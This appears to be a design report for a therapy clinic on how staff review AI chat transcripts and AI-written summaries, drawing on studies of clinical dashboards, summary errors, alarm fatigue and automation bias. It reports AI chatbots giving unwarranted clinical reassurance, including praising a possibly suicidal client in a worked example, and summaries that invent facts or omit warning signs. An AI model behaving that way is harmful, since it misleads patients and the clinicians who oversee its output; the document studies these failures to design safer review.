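The finished page lists patients on the left, ordered by the severity that the AI model assigned. Names of patients with unread conversations are in bold. Staff can change the rating and mark the patient as reviewed. The middle of the page has a coloured dot for each key question, with a small meter where the patient gave a score out of 10. Clicking a dot opens the part of the conversation about that symptom, and staff can correct the symptom's severity too. The right side has a summary, with space for notes, above the raw log.

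Editable ratings let a reviewer add information the software doesn't have, for example that a colleague phoned the client that morning. But if a reviewer lowers a rating by mistake, the client moves down the list for everyone. The clinic's screen should therefore show the original rating next to the new one, with the name of the person who changed it. A new alert should also move the client back near the top.

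A severity list also reflects the kind of work its writers do. RECOVER puts feeling down or depressed in its lowest severity category. That makes sense for a surgical team looking for signs of infection, but it would be dangerous in a therapy clinic, which can copy the layout but has to write its own list.

### Summaries and trends in MIND

MIND (Zou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a dashboard for mental health clinicians. It combines session notes and transcripts with questionnaire scores and data from phones and wearables, such as sleep and steps. Five clinicians helped design it, one of whom said that they often have only about five minutes to review a patient. The first versions were mostly charts, which the clinicians found overwhelming. They preferred short text, with charts available when they wanted to check something.

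The final version runs in time order, from the patient's medical history through the last session to what has changed since. Each finding is a single short statement on a card. A button on the card opens the evidence, which may be a chart or a highlighted passage in the notes.

For most trends, statistical tests check the raw numbers for rises, falls and unusual days, and fixed templates turn the results into sentences. The language model then combines and rewords these sentences without judging the numbers itself. This makes an invented trend less likely, though the researchers acknowledge that the rewording can still change the meaning. The charts also show where data are missing.

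The clinic could treat its weekly distress ratings the same way. The software would calculate the change in ratings and show how many conversations the change is based on, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake two chats in June for a pattern.

Zou and colleagues tested MIND with 16 licensed clinicians, who reviewed two simulated patients for six minutes each. They used MIND for one patient and a plainer dashboard, with the same kinds of data in four separate tabs, for the other. All 16 preferred MIND. On a seven-point scale, they rated it higher than the plainer dashboard for revealing hidden information (5.75 versus 3.93) and for saving time (6.25 versus 4.69). Their ratings of clinical relevance and trustworthiness hardly differed between the two, and their scores on a standard workload questionnaire were also similar.

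The researchers told the clinicians that nobody would grade their reviews or count the insights they found. The study therefore shows which screen clinicians liked, but not which one helped them understand the patient better. The participants also already viewed AI favourably, averaging 8 out of 10 on an attitude scale.

### What therapists did with AI summaries

In *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling*, Wang, Escamilla and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how therapists use a summary. They built TheraTrack, which combines a client's journals, mood records and other therapy homework with an AI summary linked to the original entries. Fourteen therapists explored it for 15 to 20 minutes, using one simulated client.

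Eleven of the 14 therapists strongly agreed that the summaries reduced their workload. Several compared the summary with their own reading of the client's entries. When the two differed, the therapist had to work out why, without assuming that either was right. This checking is useful, but it uses up some of the time the summary saves.

The checking may also decrease with practice. One therapist said she needed the detailed summary at first to trust the system, but would prefer a "highlights" version after using it for a while. A single session can't show how much checking remains after six months.

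RECOVER's test with staff was even smaller. Two patient coordinators, a doctor and a clinical researcher used the page to find one invented patient, review the latest report, add a comment and mark the patient as reviewed. They finished the tasks within two minutes on average, some with hints from the researchers, and gave the page 93.75 out of 100 for usability. They especially liked the coloured view but worried about the safety of the AI's conversations with patients. One coordinator asked that the screen keep the word "discussion" for live contact with staff and use something like "patient reported" for the AI chats. The clinic should make the same distinction, because a colleague who reads "discussed suicidal thoughts" may assume that a clinician has already dealt with them.

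Five patients tried the voice assistant and gave it 85 out of 100. All five said it covered the details of their symptoms at least as well as contacting their care team would. Several also told it about personal symptoms they hadn't mentioned in the other tasks, such as low mood or a fever. This gives staff more information, but it also puts more private details on the screen. The patients had all taken part in the earlier interviews, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that involving them from the design stage may have made the results more positive.

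None of these three studies counted missed cases. To do that, researchers could put a warning sign in a transcript, leave it out of the summary, and count how many reviewers find it in their usual review time. Until someone runs such a test, the preference results are a reasonable guide to layout but weak evidence about safety.

### CareCall and the social workers' workload

CareCall, from the Korean company NAVER, has a similar screen and has been in everyday use. Its AI phones socially isolated people once or twice a week and chats with them for two or three minutes. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI* (Jo, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot in Seoul in the summer of 2022 with 301 middle-aged people living alone, most on low incomes. The city hired 14 part-time social workers to follow up the calls. The researchers interviewed five of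 them, who each worked 16 hours a week and were each responsible for 20 to 28 people.

The social workers' screen showed five measures for each person (meals, sleep, general health, going out and exercise), each marked as positive, negative or unknown. It also had emergency alerts, such as for chest pain, and recordings of the calls. When a recording suggested a problem, the social worker phoned the person and, if necessary, wrote a report for the local officials in charge of that person's care.

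The social workers felt that CareCall saved them a lot of work. One followed 26 people and doubted she could call them all twice a week, since a call between people might last 30 minutes. At that length, 52 calls would take 26 hours, while listening to 52 three-minute recordings takes 2.6 hours.

This comparison makes the AI look better than it is, because a lonely person gets more from half an hour with a social worker than from three minutes with a machine. The AI calls in Seoul were also made in addition to officials' existing calls, not in place of them. Jo and colleagues interviewed the staff but did not measure their hours.

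The calls also created new work. People asked the AI for free lunches, help with medical costs or someone to go with them to the doctor. The Seoul social workers had no power to arrange any of this and could only pass the requests on. In some other places, the welfare officers who monitored the calls could sign people up for meals directly. The clinic should expect requests like these and give them their own place on the screen, with the name of someone who can act on them. Otherwise they will clutter the alert list or go unnoticed in the transcripts.

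The recordings also contained things that the five measures didn't cover in detail. Two social workers learned from the conversations that people had been in hospital, then called to ask why and offer support. Over time the social workers learned which people to worry about, and at least one concentrated on them. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves less attention for someone who has a job and friends and whose situation suddenly gets worse.

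### Why the AI's replies must be visible

If the screen showed only the client's words, the reviewer would miss what the client has been told and some of what the client meant, although there would be less text to read and misread. For example, "Yes, I think so" could be an answer to "Are you sleeping better?" or to "Are you thinking of ending your life?"

While designing RECOVER, the staff read test conversations and objected to several of the AI's friendly replies. In one, the AI told the patient, "You are maintaining well." A coordinator pointed out that this was a clinical assessment, which the AI was not supposed to make, and that a good appetite was not enough to justify it. In another, the AI suggested that more frequent bowel movements weren't necessarily a concern. A coordinator called that reply "scary". The danger in both cases was that the AI's reassurance might persuade a patient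 not to report a problem.

CareCall's developers found similar faults. The AI once answered "Congratulations!" when a person said they felt unwell. A social worker also noticed that it kept asking people with severe back pain, who could barely walk, whether they had exercised. Reviewers who see such replies can apologise for them or correct them when they call, but if they see only the client's side, they may not understand why the client is angry or has stopped answering.

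After changing the instructions, Yang and colleagues checked the AI's replies in 200 random turns from conversations with 15 patients and found no assessments, misunderstandings or invented facts. The result does not cover the AI's summaries. Finding no errors in 200 turns is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5% per turn. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 18% of 13-turn conversations would contain at least one. The replies should therefore stay on the screen even after a test finds no errors.

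### How summaries fail

The simplest failure is omission. A summary has to leave out most of the conversation, and the model may leave out the one sentence that matters. An omission is hard to notice because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

The opposite failure is invention, where the summary contains something the client never said. This can be a made-up fact or a small change in certainty, such as "plans to see a friend" for a client who wrote that they might. A reviewer who has a reason to check the transcript can catch an invention.

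A summary can also be falsely reassuring when every statement in it is true. "No suicidal thoughts reported" is accurate even if the AI never asked about them. Yang and colleagues found a cause of this problem. When patients began with a remark such as "I'm feeling great", the AI often treated all 13 questions as answered and skipped the rest. In tests with a patient who reported no particular discomfort, one model covered only 56% of the topics, but it covered 94% when the researchers made it list the status of every question before each reply. A screen should therefore have separate marks for "no" and "not asked". CareCall's "unknown" category at least avoids recording a missing answer as a good sign.

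Finally, a reviewer may adopt the summary's framing of the client's problem, because whatever comes first on the screen is likely to influence how they read the rest. If the first line is about work stress, the reviewer may read everything below it as work stress, including signs of violence at home. The therapists who tried TheraTrack worried most about new colleagues. One had recently met a master's student who treated whatever the textbook said as the truth, and feared that beginners would treat a tidy AI summary the same way. Experience may not fully protect reviewers, though. One of the MIND clinicians said, "I trust AI fully," and a TheraTrack therapist with eight years in practice said that the charts shaped how she read the summary.

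### How often clinical summaries contain errors

Recent measurements suggest that omissions are more common than inventions. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize 25 hospital stays. They used software to pick out important sentences that each summary didn't cover, and two doctors reviewed up to ten of these per summary. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as meaningful omissions. The real number could be higher, since the doctors didn't search for omissions beyond that list, but the count would be lower if both doctors had to agree.

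Lin and colleagues also cite two earlier evaluations. In one, clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 inventions in 147 AI summaries of patient charts. In the other, 47% of emergency department summaries by GPT-4 had omissions and 42% had inventions. At these rates, if the clinic summarised all its 2,000 weekly conversations, between about 70 and 840 of the summaries would contain an invention.

Part of this range comes from the models. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) evaluated open models and reports 150 unsupported facts and 111 contradicted ones in 100 summaries by Phi3, compared with 46 unsupported and 102 contradicted for DeepSeek-v2. Newer models have since replaced both, but the clinic still can't assume that similarly fluent models make similar mistakes.

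Invention rates depend on what counts as an invention. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites earlier rates of 15% to 35% for clinical notes, and points out that such studies usually counted any statement without direct support in the source. Under that rule, a reasonable clinical inference counts as an invention. A therapist may find "possible panic attack" a useful label for a racing heart and a fear of dying, but the screen should mark it as an inference because the therapist may have a different explanation.

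The most favourable result comes from *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), where two clinicians judged 97 of 104 health record summaries accurate. Most of the exceptions involved rare illnesses or the order of events over long periods. Errors in the order of events are a particular concern for the trend layer, because whether a client became depressed before or after they stopped drinking changes the conversation they need.

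Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. In *CARE* (2026), pairs of clinicians marked important sentences that a summary had left out. On a scale where 1 means identical choices, their agreement was 0.85 for summaries of hospital stays but 0.72 for summaries of doctor–patient conversations. The clinic's summaries are also of conversations, so its therapists may disagree at least as much.

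None of these measurements covers a client's chats with an AI. To get its own figure, the clinic could have two therapists read 100 full transcripts, write down what a colleague would need to know, and only then read the summaries. A therapist who reads the summary first may not notice what it leaves out.

### What can be done about it

RECOVER, MIND and TheraTrack all let the reviewer move from an AI-written statement to the text or data behind it. This is a good way to catch made-up statements, because they will have no source or one that doesn't support them. Clinicians in the MIND and TheraTrack studies said that being able to check the sources made them trust the system more.

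But a link helps only if the reviewer clicks on it, and a sentence the summary left out has no link. Wang and colleagues make the same point, and warn that even a traceable summary can omit context or give too much weight to a striking detail. Links could also make a reviewer feel that someone has already checked the summary.

Finding omissions requires a separate check that starts from the transcript. Lin and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences doctors would include in their own summaries. A language model then checks whether the AI's summary covers the highest-ranked sentences, and the software lists any that are missing. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary, so checking 2,000 summaries a week would cost the clinic $60 to $260.

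The method would need adapting because what a hospital doctor writes down is a poor guide to what a therapist needs. A version trained on therapists' notes would also reproduce their habits, including any tendency to leave out the AI's mistakes. With only 5.6 confirmed omissions out of as many as ten suggestions, the reviewer would have to read some suggestions that don't matter.

For risk, the clinic can use a simpler rule and show the client's exact words on the screen. The software should copy the passage from the transcript, with the messages before and after it, so that the language model cannot soften it. The passage should appear above the summary, so that the reviewer's first impression comes from the client rather than the AI.

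Summaries also need a length limit. The long notes in the g-AMIE study probably slowed the reviewing physicians, and MIND keeps most of its statements to fewer than 15 words. But a shorter summary leaves out more, so the limit is safe only if reviewers can easily open the full text. Some of the clinicians who tried MIND were uneasy about keeping verbatim transcripts in a medical record, because of the harm a leak could do. Reviewers can't check a summary without the transcript, so instead of removing transcripts, the clinic could restrict them to the people involved in the client's care and log each time someone opens one.

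### An example: two minutes between appointments

Suppose Marek, a client in his forties who became depressed after a divorce, opens the AI chat at 1.35 on a Tuesday afternoon. He writes that he slept about three hours and that the breathing exercise helped a little. Then he adds, "I've sorted the paperwork so Anna won't have to deal with any of it. My brother took the dog on Sunday."

The AI replies that getting organised is a great step and that Marek seems to be taking back control. "Yeah," he writes. "Feels calmer now it's decided." The AI offers to help him plan a relaxing evening. Marek answers, "No need. Thanks for everything," and closes the app.

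A poor summary of this might be:

> Marek slept badly but found the breathing exercise helpful. He has made progress with practical tasks and arranged care for his dog. He feels calmer, and his mood is improving. He did not report suicidal thoughts.

Most of these statements have some basis in the chat, but the result is dangerous. They leave out "now it's decided" and the possible goodbye. "Mood improving" is invented, and "arranged care" may be too, since Marek may have given the dog away for good. The line about suicidal thoughts is falsely reassuring because the AI never asked about them. "Progress" comes from the AI's cheerful interpretation, which a hurried therapist could easily adopt.

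A better summary would be:

> Marek may be preparing for suicide. He wrote that he had "sorted the paperwork so Anna won't have to deal with any of it", that his brother had taken the dog, and that he felt "calmer now it's decided". He slept about three hours. His last message was "Thanks for everything." The AI praised him for getting organised but did not ask what he had decided or whether he was thinking of suicide.

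This version also has a frame, which could be wrong. Marek may have finished his divorce papers and be moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The word "possible" allows for that, and the therapist can judge for herself from the quotations.

She opens her copy of the alert at 1.50, with her next client due in two minutes. At about 240 words a minute, she could read 480 words in that time if she did nothing else. The screen should show fewer than 240 words.

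| Position | What the therapist sees |
|---|---|
| Top line | Marek, red alert at 1.42 p.m. The duty reviewer has not opened it yet. Someone must try to reach him by 2.42 p.m. |
| Reason | Possible preparation for suicide. Suicidal thoughts today: not asked. |
| Passage | The messages from "I've sorted the paperwork" to "Thanks for everything", including the AI's replies |
| Background | Suicidal thoughts in March, no known attempt. Last appointment nine days ago. Links to his safety plan and emergency contact. |
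| Trend | Distress rose for three weeks (14 conversations) and fell sharply today (1 conversation). |
| Actions | Call Marek; ask the duty reviewer to call; open the full transcript; close the alert with a reason |

The screen shows the passage, with the better summary one click away, because the passage is more useful at this point. On the trend line, a green arrow for today's fall in distress would suggest recovery, but a sudden calm after weeks of distress can also be a warning sign. The screen should show the change and the number of conversations it is based on, and leave the interpretation to the therapist.

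She knows that the divorce papers were due this week, which makes the innocent explanation more likely, but only Marek can say what he has decided. A client is waiting outside, so she phones the duty reviewer, makes sure he will call Marek now, and tells him what she knows about the divorce. Neither of them has to read the full transcript before the call, but the software should require a full reading before anyone closes the alert as false. The reviewer should also report the AI's reply as an error, whatever Marek meant.

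## Why reviewers miss things

Even a good screen depends on someone reading its output carefully. The therapist who opened Marek's alert phoned the duty reviewer, but on another day she might have closed it out of habit because so many earlier alerts had been false. She might have read "sorted the paperwork" as ordinary news, because clients' news is nearly always ordinary. Or she might have believed the cheerful summary. Researchers have studied these failures separately, as alarm fatigue, missed rare targets, and automation bias.

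The clinic should also distinguish between the reasons reviewers miss things, because a remedy for one can make another worse. More accurate software sends fewer false alerts, which reduces alarm fatigue. But reviewers then trust the software more and see fewer of its mistakes, so they may be less prepared for the next mistake.

### Alarms in intensive care

In 2010, a patient at a US hospital died after a monitor repeatedly signalled a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

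Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The units treated 461 patients in that time. The monitors produced about 2.6 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 per occupied bed per day, so a nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

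Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms warning of six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were false too. True alarms often needed no action either. The monitors correctly detected 168 episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast rhythm, not counting those of one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the 168 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

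Drew and colleagues counted alarms and did not observe the staff, so their figures show why nurses might stop responding but not how many real emergencies the nurses missed. Some causes of the alarms were simple to fix. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody had adjusted the standard limits.

### Reminders in primary care

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records to measure how 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York responded to software alerts. The software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, for example that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of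 the drug warnings.

Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each additional reminder was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance. If one clinician accepts 20%, the model predicts about 14% for a similar colleague who gets one more reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

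The study compared clinicians with one another, so some other trait of the clinicians who received many reminders could explain part of the pattern. It also counted every rejected reminder the same way, even when the doctor missed nothing by rejecting it, for example because the patient had already been vaccinated at a pharmacy.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians tire of an alert simply from seeing it often. If they do, acceptance of a new reminder should start high and then fall. Only one of six new reminders showed this pattern. It was for flu vaccines, which patients who came late in the season had probably already had. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and the researchers cite an earlier study in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The clinic could counter familiarity by changing how its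 alerts look from time to time, but the New York results suggest that sending fewer uninformative alerts would help more.

The findings on repeated reminders are the most relevant to therapy. When the New York clinicians had dismissed the first reminder about a patient, they dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first one. A reviewer who has closed four weekly alerts about a client's long-standing suicidal thoughts may close the fifth the same way, so the screen should show any new detail first.

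### Why volume is only part of the problem

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The number of alerts bothered the doctors mainly when the alerts were repetitive or irrelevant, or when several appeared at once. Timing mattered too. One doctor described opening a patient's chart for a specific purpose and getting a prompt to update the resuscitation plan, which was not a priority at that moment.

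The same doctors put up with alerts that fitted their responsibilities, even ones they often dismissed. One was grateful for alerts about medicines at discharge because a mistake could be disastrous and the doctor was legally responsible. Alerts sent to a whole team tended to wait. "If it was sent to everyone, it's everyone's job," one said. This supports having a single duty reviewer.

Alert fatigue also took different forms. Some doctors overlooked alerts completely, especially small icons that didn't interrupt them. Others recognised an alert by its title or colour and dismissed it unread, which often felt efficient rather than tiring. Sometimes a doctor read the alert but found it too much work to interpret. One doctor doubted that bright colours would help after the twentieth alert of the day, and paid most attention to alerts of about ten words, close to the nine in the reason line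 on Marek's alert.

These accounts come from 20 people, who could not report alerts they never noticed. A larger literature suggests that the number of alerts still has some effect. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 computer alerts a shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who got fewer than 10. That study also relied partly on self-reports. The clinic's reviewers would get about eight alerts per working day, which is low by comparison, though reading a conversation about suicide is more draining than dismissing a drug warning.

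### Reading alerts in a queue

An alert in a review queue makes no noise and stays there until someone closes it, whereas a bedside alarm interrupts the nurse and may stop before anyone arrives. Reviewers are therefore less likely to lose an alert among other sounds, but they can put it off, or close a dozen in a row at the end of the day. They also have only the text to check it against. A nurse who hears a false alarm for a stopped heart can look at the patient and see them brushing their teeth.

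*Implementation of a Multidevice Telemonitoring Program for Home-Based Nursing Care in Quebec* (Castonguay, Paré and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 home care nurses who used a similar queue, on a dashboard, to follow heart failure patients. Each nurse had only one to five such patients, yet the nurses described fatigue and disengagement, especially from alerts about minor changes or patients they didn't know. One who had covered for colleagues said, "I just did the bare minimum." The dashboard was also separate from the nurses' other software, so they had to switch between systems more and enter data repeatedly. The programme didn't track alert numbers or response times, so the study can't show how many alerts were too many.

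The clinic's duty reviewer will often handle alerts about other therapists' clients, like the covering nurse. The background line on the screen and a quick call to the therapist each help a little.

One advantage of a queue is that the software can record how long each alert stayed open and how long the reviewer spent on it. If someone dismisses an alert about a ten-message conversation as false after eight seconds, they can't have read the conversation. But Newton and colleagues warn against judging alert fatigue by speed alone. A skilled reviewer may recognize a case quickly, and a confusing alert may take longer to judge. The clinic should use the times to choose which decisions a colleague checks, not to rank its staff.

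Better detection also achieves little if no one acts on it. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of wearable monitors in hospitals. The devices consistently detected deterioration earlier, but results for intensive-care transfers and length of stay were mixed. Nurses faced several difficulties, including alarm overload.

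### When the thing to find is rare

Reviewers can miss problems because problems are rare, even when false alerts haven't worn them down. In visual search experiments, people look through many images for a target, such as a weapon in a picture of luggage, and they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Too Much of the Same* (2026), which is about AI systems that pass some cases to people, cites several of these experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. One found the effect in newly trained airport screeners, so it isn't limited to untrained volunteers.

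There are two common explanations. People who seldom find anything may stop searching sooner. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target, and so dismiss doubtful ones.

The effect also appears when people label data for AI systems. In experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the items. Combining the judgements of more people usually reduced errors, but not misses in that condition, because the majority usually missed the target.

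This matters if the clinic plans to have several people vote on difficult conversations. Suppose three reviewers each independently miss 60% of the real cases. A majority vote would miss about 65%. If one worried reviewer were enough to raise a concern, the three would miss only about 22%, but would also raise more false alarms. Real reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle signs, so the gain would be smaller.

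#### Does this apply to transcripts?

Giving up early is probably less of a problem with a ten-message chat than with an X-ray image, at least if the reviewer reads every message. A reader goes through a transcript in order, while someone searching an image can fail to look at part of it. A reviewer who skims can miss part of a transcript in the same way. A client's plain statement about wanting to die is also easier to recognise than a knife half hidden behind a laptop.

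The higher demand for evidence probably does carry over, because many warning signs in conversation are ambiguous. Marek's messages could describe a finished divorce or a planned suicide. A reviewer who has read 99 harmless conversations in a row has good statistical grounds for expecting the hundredth to be harmless too, but it is a mistake to act on that expectation alone. At Cerebral's ratio of 20 to 1, a 5% chance of danger justifies a closer look, so a reviewer should not close an alert just because the client is probably fine.

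How rare real cases are depends on what the clinic asks its reviewers to read.

| What the reviewer reads | Items a week | Real cases among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, at 99% specificity | 39 | 19 | 49% |
| Alerts, at 95% specificity | 118 | 19 | 16% |
| Alerts for a rare problem, such as threats to others | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| A random 5% sample of all conversations | 100 | 1 | 1% |

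Good flagging therefore protects reviewers against the effect, because in the best case about half of the alerts are real. Readers are most exposed to it when they review the random sample, or when therapists do their routine reading before appointments. Nobody appears to have measured the effect in people reading AI conversations, so the clinic can't say how many cases its sample readers miss.

Evidence from breast screening is somewhat encouraging, because radiologists there look for something even rarer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women. Radiologists who read the images with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. Their reading workload was 44% lower, and radiologists in both groups correctly cleared the same share of healthy women. Software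 can evidently help people find rare things, though the trial used a well-tested system on a narrow task.

### When reviewers trust the AI too much

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors simply go along with an AI (automation bias), using a task close to the clinic's, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

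- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines
- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four. Fifteen missed the diabetic emergency. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

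All the doctors worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made similar mistakes on their own. A doctor who misses a blood clot in an AI draft might also have missed it in the patient's message. The sample was small, and no real patient was waiting for the reply. But 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and the researchers suggest that this may have made the doctors less vigilant. In a working clinic, errors would probably be rarer than four in 18, which could make them even harder to catch.

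Other experiments have compared people's performance with and without an AI error. The first three rows are from Sánchez's review, and the last is from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025.

| Who took part | The AI's error | Score with the error | Score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | Suggested the wrong rating for a mammogram | 19.8% rated correctly | 79.7%, when the suggestion was right |
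| Very experienced radiologists | The same | 45.5% rated correctly | 82.3%, when the suggestion was right |
| Ten breast-screening readers | Did not mark a cancer | 39% of these cancers found | 71%, without AI |
| 44 doctors with 20 hours of training about AI | Gave wrong advice in three of six cases | 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9%, with no planted errors |

The radiologists' performance fell very sharply, but the experiment was a harsh test. The suggestions were falsely presented as coming from an AI, the first ten were all correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, which is a higher error rate than real systems have. The score in the 2025 trial appears to average all six cases. If so, the effect on the three cases with bad advice was larger than the table suggests. Every doctor in that trial had the training, so the trial shows that training didn't prevent the problem,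 but it can't show whether training reduced it.

The row on unmarked cancers is the most worrying for the clinic, because readers found far fewer of these cancers with the AI than they did alone. A therapist who knows that software has checked every conversation may similarly read the unflagged ones less carefully before an appointment. The study had only ten readers and an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

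Reviewers can rely too much on advice from people as well as from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine. A second reviewer who can see that a colleague has already judged an alert false may give it only a brief look.

### Which errors reviewers do catch

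Some studies are more favourable to human review. *For the record*, a review of AI that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, 50 AI drafts contained one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. The physicians who reviewed g-AMIE's notes also removed invented details, although their edits did not improve its work overall.

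*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias in real consultations. If doctors had been copying the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from those of doctors without it, but a classifier could hardly distinguish the two. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about whether the doctors would have noticed a serious mistake, because the analysis compared notes and included no planted errors.

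Reviewers may mostly catch errors that contradict something they already know, which would explain the results together. An emergency doctor, for example, knows whether the patient got a splint. But in the message experiment, the AI missed the meaning of a child's symptoms, and the doctor could notice this only by diagnosing the child again from the start. *For the record* likewise suggests that omissions are especially hard to spot.

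The clinic's reviewer wasn't present at the conversation, so they will notice an omission only if they know what to look for. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of software work that found the same weakness. The study's 36 participants supervised an AI that wrote code, and they felt confident while missing hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. A reviewer would do better with questions such as "Did the AI ask about suicide?" and "Has the client mentioned stopping a medicine?" than with a general check such as "Does this look all right?"

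### Removing alerts that nobody acts on

Researchers have tested some remedies for inattention to drug warnings, medical images and clinical notes, but apparently none with people who review AI conversations. The clinic can borrow these remedies, but it has to test whether they work.

Removing useless alerts is the obvious remedy for alarm fatigue, and it saves time, but it doesn't necessarily make people read the remaining alerts more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug warnings, after which its pharmacists overrode 86% of warnings instead of 93%. The rate could have fallen this much without any change in how pharmacists handled the warnings that were left. If they override 93 of 100 warnings and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%. We therefore can't tell from these rates whether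 anyone caught more dangerous prescriptions.

The clinic could start with repeat alerts, which Ancker and colleagues consider a promising target, and with clients whose alert settings don't suit them. As with the proposed blood-pressure limits at Maasstad, it should check whether anyone ever acted usefully on the alerts before removing them.

Other hospitals have tried sorting alerts into levels, asking staff to justify overriding serious ones, and using machine learning to hide alerts that a particular clinician never accepts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that each has worked in feasibility tests at single sites. Hiding alerts based on a reviewer's habits would be risky in a therapy clinic, because if a tired reviewer kept dismissing real warnings, the software would learn to stop showing them.

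Asking for a reason is safer, and some of the Australian doctors said it made them at least skim an important alert. The clinic should ask for a reason only when a reviewer closes a red or amber alert. Reviewers should write the reason in their own words, because with a menu they may learn to click the first option.

### Planting test cases

A test case is an invented conversation that the clinic slips in among real ones. The clinic can use test cases to measure how often reviewers miss something, which it can't learn from ordinary records. Test cases also make real problems seem less rare. Airport security services similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Biro and colleagues planted errors to measure doctors' attention, but did not test whether planting them regularly improves it.

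The clinic could add five test cases a week to its random sample of 100 conversations. About six of the 105 conversations would then need attention, instead of one in 100, and the extra reading would take 15 minutes a week. If reviewers missed five of the 50 test cases they saw over ten weeks, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 22%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but not to compare individual reviewers.

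Some tests should pair a dangerous transcript with a reassuring summary, to see whether reviewers rely on the summary. The cases have to resemble real chats, including the dull parts, or staff will soon recognise them. Reviewers should know that tests exist, and the software should reveal each test as soon as the reviewer has decided what to do, before anyone calls anyone.

Test cases are harder to justify in the urgent queue. A false red alert takes the duty reviewer's attention away from real clients, and a reviewer who suspects that an alert is a test may respond more slowly to a real emergency. The clinic could instead run urgent tests as announced drills, with a second reviewer on duty.

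### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's opinion sways reviewers, they could form their own opinion first. Sánchez recommends that clinicians do this and then treat the AI's output as one more piece of evidence, but he presents the idea as part of a conceptual framework, not as a tested remedy.

The alternatives have done poorly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing the AI's reasons doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. Another approach is to make people choose between the AI's two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on difficult questions the AI had answered correctly. On those it had answered wrongly, the gain was only five points and could have been due to chance. People who saw the AI's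 output adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

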